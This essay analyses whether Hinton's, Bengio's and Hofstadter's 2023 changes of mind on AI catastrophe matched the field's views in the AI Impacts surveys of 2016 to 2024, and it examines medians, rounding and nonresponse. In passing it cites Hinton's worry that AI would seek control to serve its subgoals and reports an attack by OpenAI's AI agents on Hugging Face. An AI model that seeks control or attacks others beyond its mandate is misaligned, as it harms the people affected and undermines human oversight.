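# Whether famous researchers' changes of mind about AI risk tracked the opinion of the field

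## The conversions of 2023 and what it would mean for the field to have moved with them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill most of humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future, either because people misuse the systems or because nobody can control them. A few academics and writers had discussed this risk for decades. It gained far more eminent advocates in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for their work on neural networks, each said publicly that they had changed their minds about where AI was heading. Here, a conversion means a researcher's public announcement that he or she now takes catastrophic risk from AI much more seriously than before.

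Journalists have tended to treat the converts' views as a sign of what the wider field thinks or will soon think. When the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in September 2026 that surveys of AI researchers suggested growing concern about catastrophe, its next paragraph gave Hinton's personal estimate of the danger. Hinton's views and the field's may or may not have moved together. It is possible to check because the research group AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to researchers who had published at leading AI venues four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, in a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

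### Who changed position, and from what

Hinton announced on 1 May 2023 that he was leaving his part-time job at Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. For years he had believed that neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the connections in a brain, were inferior to actual brains, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in an interview that Hamilton (2023) quoted that week in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*. He reasoned that copies of one model running on different machines can immediately share whatever any of them learns, whereas a person who has learned quantum mechanics needs a long time to teach it to anybody else. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reported this argument from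 a talk Hinton gave two days after the news broke, along with his worry that once somebody gives such systems the ability to set their own subgoals, they will find that gaining more control helps with almost any goal.

He had also come to expect human-level AI much sooner. His earlier estimate was 20 to 50 years. In March he told CBS "20 years or less", as the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) reported, so part of the change was public a month before he resigned. By May his tentative estimate was 5 to 20 years. He did not give a probability of disaster that spring. When CBS asked him in March about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable".

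Hinton later gave numerical estimates of the risk. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, quotes him in 2024 putting his personal estimate of the existential threat at more than 50%. In late December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance of human extinction within three decades was 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations to Stop Technology From Wiping Out Humanity*. The NDTV report of September 2026 gives a figure of 10%, potentially within a decade. The first estimate has no time limit as quoted, and the other two have different ones, so they can't be read as a trend in Hinton's opinion.

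Bengio's change was slower, and he documented it better. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that humanity might lose control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument but carried on as before. Human-level AI seemed to him "decades to centuries away", the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat, and he expected society to collect large benefits long before any danger arrived. He writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he has been interested in the subject for about a decade.

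Then OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction as "visceral". His own account is less dramatic: he went looking for its failures, found some, and only over the next month or two grew impressed. GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, did better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing, and as far as he could tell its makers had changed nothing fundamental and had simply used more computing power, longer training or better data. He had meanwhile spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the rest of the gap. Putting these together, he revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew through the winter and spring, and he signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful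 than GPT-4. (Hinton did not sign, on the ground that other countries would carry on regardless.)

In July 2023, Bengio told the Australian radio programme *Background Briefing* that he put the probability of catastrophe at around 20%. According to the prediction-market page *P(Doom)*, which quotes the interview, his inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity. The product of those two is more than 25%, so some further consideration must have lowered his figure. The 20% covers any outcome he would call catastrophic, including those short of extinction.

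Douglas Hofstadter is a less clear-cut case. A cognitive scientist best known for the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he had been an energetic critic of the earlier language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast episode posted on 29 June 2023, he told Kim he had once thought it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come near a human mind. Now part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea. He gave no probability that the systems would destroy humanity, saying it was unclear but "certainly conceivable". The forum post that brought the interview to wider notice, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, adds that he had been voicing such fears in private since at least 2014. If so, the public learned of his change of mind in June 2023, but it may have happened years earlier. He also did not come to admire the models. In a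 later text, reproduced in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it a deep mistake to treat them as reliable authorities about the world.

The three conversions were not independent. Hofstadter mentioned having watched an interview with Hinton, and Bengio credited a talk Hinton gave in May for the explanation of why human-level systems would quickly become superhuman. A list of famous conversions also necessarily leaves out the famous people who did not change their minds. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, said in the same weeks that he completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter.

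On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI. A signature is weaker evidence than a conversion because it does not show whether the signatory held a different view a year earlier. The hundreds of signatories compare with the 20,066 authors for whom AI Impacts found email addresses when it prepared its survey that autumn.

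### The calendar

| Date | Events | Survey fieldwork |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | First ESPAI |
| 2019 | | A separate survey of AI researchers |
| Summer 2022 | | Second ESPAI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4; pause letter; Hinton tells CBS "20 years or less" | |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton announces that he is leaving Google | |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | |
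| 29 June 2023 | Hofstadter interview | |
| July and August 2023 | Bengio's 20%, then his essay | |
| 11–24 October 2023 | | Third ESPAI |
| December 2024 | Hinton tells the BBC 10% to 20% | Fourth ESPAI |

The 2022 and 2023 survey rounds came before and after the conversions, but also before and after ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. If researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe rose between the two rounds, Hinton and Bengio might have persuaded them, or they might equally have tried the same chatbots and reached the same conclusion on their own, which is roughly how Bengio says he changed his mind. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these influences, however large the sample. A round in February 2023 would have helped, because researchers had by then used ChatGPT for a couple of months and neither Hinton nor Bengio had announced his change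 of mind, but AI Impacts ran no survey between summer 2022 and October 2023.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the October round went to people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, so newcomers who first published in the rush after ChatGPT can't explain any change from the 2022 results. But AI Impacts recruited from twice as many venues in 2023 as in 2022. The two samples therefore do not represent quite the same population, which could account for some of the change.

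### Averages, fresh samples and returning respondents

The median is the middle answer when answers are ranked by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20%. The median is 5% and the mean is 7.6%. If the most worried researcher moves from 20% to 90%, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises to 21.6%. On questions about extinction, a minority of very high answers pulls the mean far above the median. In October 2023, the median answer to one version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A wave of conversions among people who were already worried could leave the median unchanged, because it rises only when answers at or below it move above it.

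ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, which means that AI Impacts puts the same questions to a new sample each time. A panel survey goes back to the same people. If 20 of the 100 researchers in a department called the risk serious in 2022 and 20 did in 2023, a cross-section would show no change. But ten of the worried researchers might have relaxed over the year while ten of their colleagues became worried. Only a panel, which records each person's answers in both years, would show that a fifth of the department had changed their minds.

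The main ESPAI series cannot show how many ordinary researchers changed their minds as Hinton did in the spring of 2023, because it surveys a cross-section of the field each time rather than following individuals. It measures the net movement of the group, and even that can come from different people answering the second time. The series can still show whether enough researchers moved in the same direction to shift the whole distribution.

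### What "tracked" could mean

Famous researchers' changes of mind could relate to the opinion of the field in four ways, each of which would show up differently in the surveys. Famous researchers and the field may have changed their views together, in response to the same AI systems. The famous researchers may have moved first, with the field following because they persuaded it or because it was slower to reach the same view. The field may have moved first, in which case the famous researchers who announced their changes of mind in 2023 were catching up with their juniors. Or only attention may have changed, with newspapers, politicians and researchers talking far more about catastrophe while estimates of the risk stayed about the same.

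| Hypothesis | Estimates, 2016 to 2022 | Estimates, 2022 to 2023 | Estimates, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved together | Level | Clear rise | Level |
| Famous moved first | Level | Little change | Rise |
| Field moved earlier | Rise | Level | Level |
| Only attention moved | Level | Level | Level |

"Level" here means no change beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. The patterns are less precise than the hypotheses. October 2023 was more than five months after Hinton's resignation, long enough for researchers to read the interviews and reconsider, so a field that followed him quickly would look the same as one that moved with him. A slower effect would have had until December 2024, nineteen months after the resignation, to appear. The hypothesis that the field moved earlier is hard to test because the first two ESPAI rounds were six years apart. A rise between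 them could date from 2017 or from early 2022, and the 2019 survey helps only partly because a different team ran it. The last row of the table also requires a separate measure showing that attention rose, since questions about probability don't measure attention.

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were all most concrete about how their expected dates for human-level AI had changed. Their statements about catastrophe were vaguer, and none of the three had published an earlier probability against which to measure a later one. The size of the field's shift can therefore be compared with theirs on timing. Matching them would have taken a large shift, since the midpoint of Hinton's range fell from 35 years to about 12, and Bengio's revision was larger still. On catastrophe, the surveys can show only whether the field moved in the same direction and at the same time.

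The field's views on timing and on catastrophe could well have moved differently. Bengio had already understood the argument that AI was dangerous, and his shorter timeline made him feel the danger. But a researcher can accept the shorter timeline without becoming more worried about catastrophe if he or she shares LeCun's view that greater intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. If most researchers thought this way, the field would have moved its forecasts earlier in 2023 without changing its estimates of extinction risk.

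Bengio did not think his colleagues had changed their minds as he had. In an August 2023 essay, he wrote that the arguments he had once used to set the risks aside were still common in the AI community, and he devoted much of the essay to asking why leading researchers disagreed so strongly. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that everyone moved together. But it is one man's impression, formed during a public dispute, and the colleagues who chose to argue with him were not a random sample.

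## The chance of catastrophe: one survey series from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers for probabilities, whether or not they had taken a public position. In October 2023, five months after Hinton's resignation, the median answers to its questions about catastrophe were the same as in the summer of 2022. In December 2024, the median on one question was 10%, up from 5%.

How much weight these two results can bear depends on who answered and on what exactly AI Impacts asked.

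### Four rounds and their respondents

In the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited only people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. The 2016 round had 352 respondents. The second round, reported in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), repeated almost all of the questions. AI Impacts was sharing its address list with another survey team that year, so it contacted a random half of the people who had published at the 2021 conferences. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted.

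For the 2023 round, AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and tried to reach every 2022 author instead of half of them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they first offered $50 to about 1,000 of the 20,066 addresses on their list and nothing to about 1,000 others. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everybody. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes. Excluding the 1,607 invitations that bounced, 15% of recipients (2,778 people) answered. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

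The fourth round took place in December 2024. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) answered. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. These details come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which also gives the fullest press account of the results. AI Impacts titled its own report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

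That report came out only in September 2026, so newspapers were presenting 21-month-old opinions during a new wave of alarm about AI. The figures describe what researchers thought in December 2024, so they don't capture any reaction to the events of 2025 and 2026, such as the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Researchers who think talk of extinction is nonsense might well ignore an invitation to a survey about it, so AI Impacts kept its invitations vague. In 2023 it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Some recipients could still have guessed more, because the emails named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end.

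Grace and her co-authors also looked up 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. Company researchers may have been even rarer in 2024, because the leading AI companies now publish less at the six venues, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks they are probably underrepresented. ESPAI is therefore mostly a survey of people who publish academic papers, and it is weaker evidence of what staff at the companies that build the most powerful systems think.

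### The questions

AI Impacts has asked the outcome question since 2016. Respondents first assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey then asks how positive or negative respondents expect the overall impact of HLMI on humanity to be in the long run. They divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" through three milder ones to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

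In 2022 AI Impacts added the extinction question. In the general version, respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the loss-of-control version, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 it added a third version, which is the general one with "within the next 100 years" at the end. It used all three again in 2024.

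In 2023 each respondent got the outcome question and, at the end of the survey, one randomly chosen version of the extinction question. About half got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others. Far fewer people answered an extinction question in 2022, with 149 answering the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version. The outcome question is therefore a much better guide to what changed between 2022 and 2023.

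Both questions cover more than extinction. A researcher who expects a permanent AI-backed dictatorship that leaves everyone alive could reasonably count it under either. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it doesn't know how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in about other disasters. A headline that gives "the chance of human extinction, according to AI researchers" therefore overstates what the respondents said.

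There is also some reason to doubt the exact percentages. Grace and her co-authors discuss an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates almost a million times lower than the others did. AI Impacts replies that the effect has been found only once, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject should already have seen such comparisons, yet their estimates are no lower than other people's. Even if AI Impacts is wrong, the effect on comparisons between survey rounds is limited. It worded the questions nearly the same way each time, so wording that inflates the answers should inflate them in every round.

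### The answers

| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2016 | — | 5% | — | — |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction question, general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | — | — |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| | 2024 | — | 10% | 18.3% | — |
| Extinction question, loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | — | — |
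| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | — | 51% |
| Extinction question, 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | — | 41% |
| All versions of the extinction question | 2023 | 2,637 | — | — | about 47% |
| | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

The mean of 16.2% comes from the preprint on the 2023 round by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The later journal paper plots the extinction means as bars without printing the numbers. The combined share for 2023 is a weighted average of the three shares above it. Portfolio and the other press account, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, report the same median and mean for 2024, but neither gives a figure for the outcome question. The longest-running question in the series therefore has no value for 2024, the only round in which the median for another question rose.

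One oddity in the table affects how to read everything else in it. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think the loss-of-control version more probable than the general one. Yet its median was twice as high, in 2022 and again in 2023. AI Impacts allotted the versions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have held much the same views. Their answers were in fact closer than the medians suggest. In 2023, 51% of one group and 47% of the other answered 10% or more, a gap small enough for chance to explain. (Grace and her co-authors describe these in one place as the shares answering *more* than 10%. That can't be right for the loss-of-control version, because its median would then have been above 10% too.)

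### From 2016 to October 2023

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so these figures do not show the field becoming more worried over those seven years.

The median probability of the best outcome did fall. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 medians, from the best outcome to the worst, were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5%. (They don't add up to 100% because each median was calculated separately.) By 2022 the median for "extremely good" had halved to 10%, and it was still 10% in 2023. So the typical researcher had become less optimistic about the best outcome without considering the worst one more likely. This happened before the famous researchers changed their minds, which slightly supports the hypothesis that the field's opinion shifted first, though only towards less optimism.

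Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the medians did not change on any of the three questions that AI Impacts asked in both rounds. On the outcome question, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With samples of 559 and 2,704, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about five points in that share, so the two groups of respondents very probably differed.

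The 2022 and 2023 answers may have differed without anybody changing their mind, because the 2023 round added four venues whose authors might always have been less worried. Grace and her co-authors say that the new authors' opinions resembled those of the NeurIPS and ICML authors, but their published comparison covers the dates of future AI achievements and leaves out catastrophe. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If 48% of that group still put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, as in 2022, then only 24% of the other participants can have done so. A difference that large would be surprising between two groups who agreed closely about almost every forecast.

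A more serious problem is that many people abandoned the 2022 survey. Almost a quarter of its 738 respondents never answered the outcome question, compared with fewer than 3% in 2023. If the people who left were mostly unworried, the 48% figure for 2022 was too high. In the most extreme case, where none of them would have answered 10% or more, the true share would have been 36% and there would have been no fall. That is unlikely, but a smaller difference between those who left and those who stayed could account for a good part of the drop.

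It is much less plausible that worry actually rose by October 2023 despite the measured fall. Almost all the unworried researchers would have had to drop out of the survey in 2022, or the 2023 survey would have had to miss a large number of newly worried ones. The simplest interpretation is that concern about the worst outcomes stayed level or eased slightly. The mean probability for extremely good outcomes also fell, so respondents in 2023 gave less weight on average to both extremes. Hinton and Bengio became more worried during the same months.

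Many researchers still took the risk seriously. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction. A researcher who held this view in 2022 could easily have read about Hinton's resignation, agreed that the danger was real, and given the same answer in October 2023.

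### Were eminent researchers different?

In October 2023, heavily cited respondents were about as likely as respondents overall to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59% among people with 1,000 or more citations, 56% among people with 10,000 or more, and 58% among all respondents. If Hinton and Bengio had been part of a broader change among senior researchers, concealed by the much larger number of junior respondents, the heavily cited group should have stood out.

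More experienced respondents were slightly less concerned. The share was 54% among those who had spent at least five years in their current field, 51% among those with at least ten years, and 48% among those with at least twenty. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades, so on this measure his views were closer to those of less experienced researchers than to those of his contemporaries. Researchers with many citations were less likely to answer the survey, and the most worried or most dismissive of them may not have responded. AI Impacts' journal paper also gives no breakdown by seniority for 2022, so the comparison shows what senior researchers thought after the famous researchers had changed their minds, but not whether their own views had changed.

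At least on the extinction question, answers varied more with how much thought respondents had given the subject than with their seniority. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, while those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median of 5%. The whole group's median was also 5%, so enthusiasts were not raising the overall figure. Hinton and Bengio would presumably belong in the first group, but the survey can't show that thinking about the subject made anybody worried, because worried people may think about it more.

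The corresponding figures for the outcome question are not much use. In one appendix table of the journal paper, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for respondents who had "thought more". If the two tables group respondents the same way, one must be wrong.

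The median answer to the extinction question was also higher among respondents who took their first degree in Asia (10%) than among those who took it in Europe or North America (5%). In 2023 people in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to answer the survey. A change in the mix of countries among respondents could therefore move the overall median even if nobody changed their mind.

### December 2024

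The median answer to the general version of the extinction question rose from 5% in October 2023 to 10% in December 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%, and in 2024, 26% answered 25% or more.

The change looks dramatic in the median but modest in the other two measures. The true size of the rise, if there was one, depends partly on how people use round numbers and on who answered.

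At face value, the medians fit the hypothesis that the famous researchers changed their minds first and the field followed, and fit badly with the idea that everyone moved together. The medians were level from 2016 to 2022, remained so five months after Hinton resigned, and had risen by the end of 2024. If Hinton and Bengio did change their colleagues' minds, it took more than five months, and by December 2024 their influence is hard to separate from that of more than a year of new AI systems.

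Hinton gave the BBC his estimate of 10% to 20% in the same month as the fourth round. The researchers' median and mean answers, 10% and 18.3%, were close to the two ends of his range. His estimate was more pessimistic because it covered only extinction within thirty years, while theirs also included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. Still, many researchers in his field would have given similar numbers, although newspapers had presented him as a lone defector from it. The researchers may have held such estimates before he did, since close to half of the respondents to the outcome question in the summer of 2022 already gave 10% or more.

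## Whether the rise in the median is real

People asked to estimate the probability of an uncertain event tend to choose a round number, such as 1, 5, 10 or 50%. Statisticians call this heaping, because the answers pile up on a few values with almost none in between. Heaping makes the median an awkward measure of change. The median can stay at one value while much of the group changes its answers, then jump to the next value when a few more people do.

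Suppose that 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and the other 49 answer 10%, so the median is 5%. If three researchers then move from 5% to 10%, 52 of the 100 answer 10% and the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points.

The ESPAI answers follow much the same pattern. For every version of the two catastrophe questions, in every round with a published figure, the median for all respondents has been exactly 5% or exactly 10%. In October 2023, 47% of the 1,321 respondents who got the general version of the extinction question answered 10% or more. If about 40 of them had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would already have been 10%, and there would have been no apparent rise in 2024.

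The flat stretch before that is no more reliable. In the summer of 2022, 48% of respondents to the outcome question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If another dozen of the 559 had done so, the median would have been 10% several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share fell to 38% by October 2023, and the median stayed at 5%. That ten-point fall didn't change the median, although a rise of about half that size doubled the median on the other question a year later.

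*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a median of 5% for 2016. That median is consistent with anywhere from none to just under half of respondents answering 10% or more. If that share had risen from 25% in 2016 to 48% in 2022, the median would still have been 5% in both years. The unchanged median is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis that opinion in the field shifted before its famous members changed their minds.

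### Comparing the same question

Comparing the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more, instead of the medians, doesn't show whether opinion changed between 2022 and 2024, because the two shares come from different questions. The 48% in 2022 is from the outcome question, and the 51% in 2024 is from the extinction question, with all three versions pooled. In October 2023 AI Impacts put both questions to nearly the same people, and 38% answered 10% or more on the outcome question, compared with 46.5% on the pooled extinction question. One possible reason is that respondents to the outcome question have to divide 100% among five outcomes, so a high figure for the worst one leaves less for the other four. Whatever the reason, switching questions changes the share by eight or nine points, which is more than the three-point difference between the 2022 and 2024 figures.

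The extinction question can be compared directly between 2023 and 2024. Across all versions of the question, the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more rose from 46.5% to 51%. On the general version alone, the share was 47% in 2023, and the 2024 median of 10% means it was at least 50% that year.

Heaping cannot explain all of the change in the answers, though. If 4.5% of respondents had moved from 5% to 10%, the mean would have risen by about 0.2 points. For the general version it rose by 2.1 points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. To produce that rise, the same 4.5% would each have had to move from 5% to about 50%. Perhaps some respondents already above 10% went higher instead. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents answered 25% or more in 2024, and the matching figure for 2023 would show whether the top of the distribution grew. Anyone can calculate that figure from the anonymised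 answers that Grace and colleagues put online for their paper.

### Sampling error

Even if no researchers changed their minds, two surveys would give slightly different results because different people answered. For a share *p* among *n* answers, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,321 answers and a share near 50%, the margin is about 2.7 points, which means that about 95% of random samples of that size from the same field would give a share within 2.7 points of the true one.

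The median is 10% or higher whenever more than half of respondents answer at least 10%, so it matters which of the ranges include 50%.

| Question and round | Share answering 10% or more | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, 2022 | 48% | 44–52% |
| Outcome question, 2023 | 38% | 36–40% |
| Extinction question, general version, 2023 | 47% | 44% to just under 50% |
| Extinction question, all versions, 2023 | 46.5% | 45–48% |
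| Extinction question, all versions, 2024 | 51% | 48–54% |

In 2024 the range extends from just below half to just above it, so a second survey of the same size in the same week could easily have produced a median of 5%. The 2022 median on the outcome question could just as easily have been 10%. The 2023 medians in the table are more secure, although the median for the general version is only slightly more so.

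The difference between the two pooled shares has a margin of error of about 3.2 points. The measured rise of 4.5 points is larger than that, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true rise could be anything from about 1 point to about 8. The mean rose by 2.1 points, which is only slightly more than its margin of error would be under two assumptions. If the standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the mean) was around 22 points in both rounds, and about half of the 2024 respondents got the general version as in 2023, that margin is about 2 points.

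Comparing the 2022 and 2023 answers to the extinction question reveals very little about whether opinion changed. The median was 5% in both years. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, so the share who put the risk at 10% or more has a margin of error of 8 percentage points either way. That share could have risen or fallen by several points undetected.

These margins are also too small. In 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts wrote to every author whose address it could find, rather than to a random sample, and the authors chose whether to answer. The formula accounts for random sampling error, but not for some kinds of researchers being more likely to answer than others.

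### Wording

The survey randomly assigned each respondent one version of the extinction question, so differences between the versions are its cleanest comparison. In 2023, the median for the loss-of-control version was twice that for the general version, although the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more were only four points apart. The medians differed so much because answers cluster on round numbers.

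That gap between the two versions of the question is almost as large as the rise between 2023 and 2024. The median was 10% for the loss-of-control version in 2023 and 10% for the pooled answers in 2024, so comparing those figures shows no rise, although the median for the general version doubled over the same period.

The version with the 100-year limit had the lowest share of respondents answering 10% or more, at 41%. The share for the loss-of-control version was ten points higher, a gap too large to be explained by chance and more than twice the change over the following year. Anyone comparing rounds should therefore check that the versions appear in the same proportions. If AI Impacts had given each version to a third of the respondents in 2023, instead of favouring the general one, the pooled share would have been 46.3% rather than 46.5%. A different mix in 2024 could not have produced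 51% unless nearly everyone got the loss-of-control version.

The experiment by Karger and colleagues suggests that people who mean "extremely unlikely" may write a small whole number, which would inflate the results. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. It adds that the many respondents who wrote 10% or 50% can hardly all have meant a tiny fraction of 1%. This is a reasonable answer for the middle of the distribution, but it leaves open how seriously to take the difference between 5% and 10%, since a researcher who thinks the risk is "small but not negligible" might write 5% one day and 10% another.

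### Changes in the invitation list

The list of people AI Impacts invites has changed from round to round. The effect of this depends on how much a group's share of the respondents changed and how much its answers differ from those of other respondents. If the share of respondents who took their first degree in Asia rose by ten percentage points, and they were ten points more likely than others to answer 10% or more, the overall share giving such answers would rise by one point. A one-point rise can sometimes double the median, because the median is so close to the edge of a cluster of identical answers, but it would explain less than a quarter of the rise in the share answering 10% or more.

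The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts went from surveying authors at two venues to surveying authors at six. It describes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the top machine learning conferences and says people often consider AAAI and IJCAI "tier 1.5", with a wider range of topics. Authors who work on planning or logic might well worry less about runaway AI than authors who train large neural networks. This makes the 2023 fall on the outcome question harder to interpret, although the added authors would have had to differ greatly from the others to explain all of it.

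AI Impacts used the same six venues in 2024, so the venues cannot explain the later rise, but the list of authors was different. The 2023 round went to people who had published in 2022, nearly all of them before ChatGPT came out. The 2024 round went to people who had published in 2023, so it was the first that could include researchers drawn into the field by the excitement over ChatGPT. If those newcomers were more worried than established researchers, the field's median could rise without any established researcher changing their mind. That would still be a change in the field's opinion, though not the kind of conversion Hinton went through.

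AI Impacts invited some people to the 2024 survey by mistake and later removed their responses. By Portfolio's figures, they made up 23% of those who answered. Removing them was right, because they don't belong to the population being surveyed. It would distort the comparison with 2023 only if that year's list had included similar people who weren't removed, and there is no sign that it did. Even if such people had also made up 23% of the 2023 respondents, their presence would explain the whole rise only if no more than about 31% of them had answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of the other respondents. The mistaken invitations do make the 2024 response rate of 10% hard to interpret, since some of the people who didn't respond should not have been invited.

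The survey probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies. This is a more serious gap, mainly because their views matter so much to the general question of what experts think, but it probably has little effect on the trend. If these staff fell from 10% of respondents to 5%, and were 20 points less likely than academics to give an answer of 10% or more, the overall share giving such an answer would rise by one point. They might equally be more worried than academics, in which case the share would fall. In 2023, respondents from industry and from universities both had medians of at least 5%.

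### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not answer, and neither did about 90% of those it invited in 2024. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer, the results will overstate the worry in the field, an error called nonresponse bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published after the 2023 results made headlines, raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards an alarmist view.

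A survey's result can depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) surveyed an audience using a lightly altered form of the general version. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among the researchers in 2023. The paper puts the audience's self-selection first among several possible reasons for the difference, which also include the altered wording, the use of answer bands and two more years of AI progress.

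To prevent this problem, AI Impacts kept its invitations vague, paid respondents and sent repeated reminders. People who open the questionnaire can see at most three pages before they have to answer a question, and only the third mentions extinction. About 15% of those who opened it in 2023 left without answering, so few people can have left because of that page. In 2022 AI Impacts also varied the logos on its invitations, using those of Oxford University, two organisations known for their interest in AI risk, its own or none. Before reminders, the response rates were all 8% or 9%, although AI Impacts admits that this was not a careful experiment.

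The survey's comparison of respondents with non-respondents also gives some idea of the size of the bias. Women were less likely to answer and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the authors, so their lower response rate can't shift the totals much. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of the risk. Their underrepresentation biases the results in the opposite direction from the one critics suspect, so a perfectly representative survey would have found slightly more worry.

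These comparisons can detect only differences that AI Impacts could look up, such as sex, country and seniority. Two researchers who match on all three can hold opposite opinions about AI risk, and the worried one may still be the one who responds. AI Impacts argues that enthusiasts cannot have created the 5% median, because respondents who had barely thought about the subject had the same median as everybody else. This is weaker evidence that enthusiasts had no effect at all, because answers cluster on round numbers. Two groups can both have a median of 5% even if 20% of one and 48% of the other answer 10% or more.

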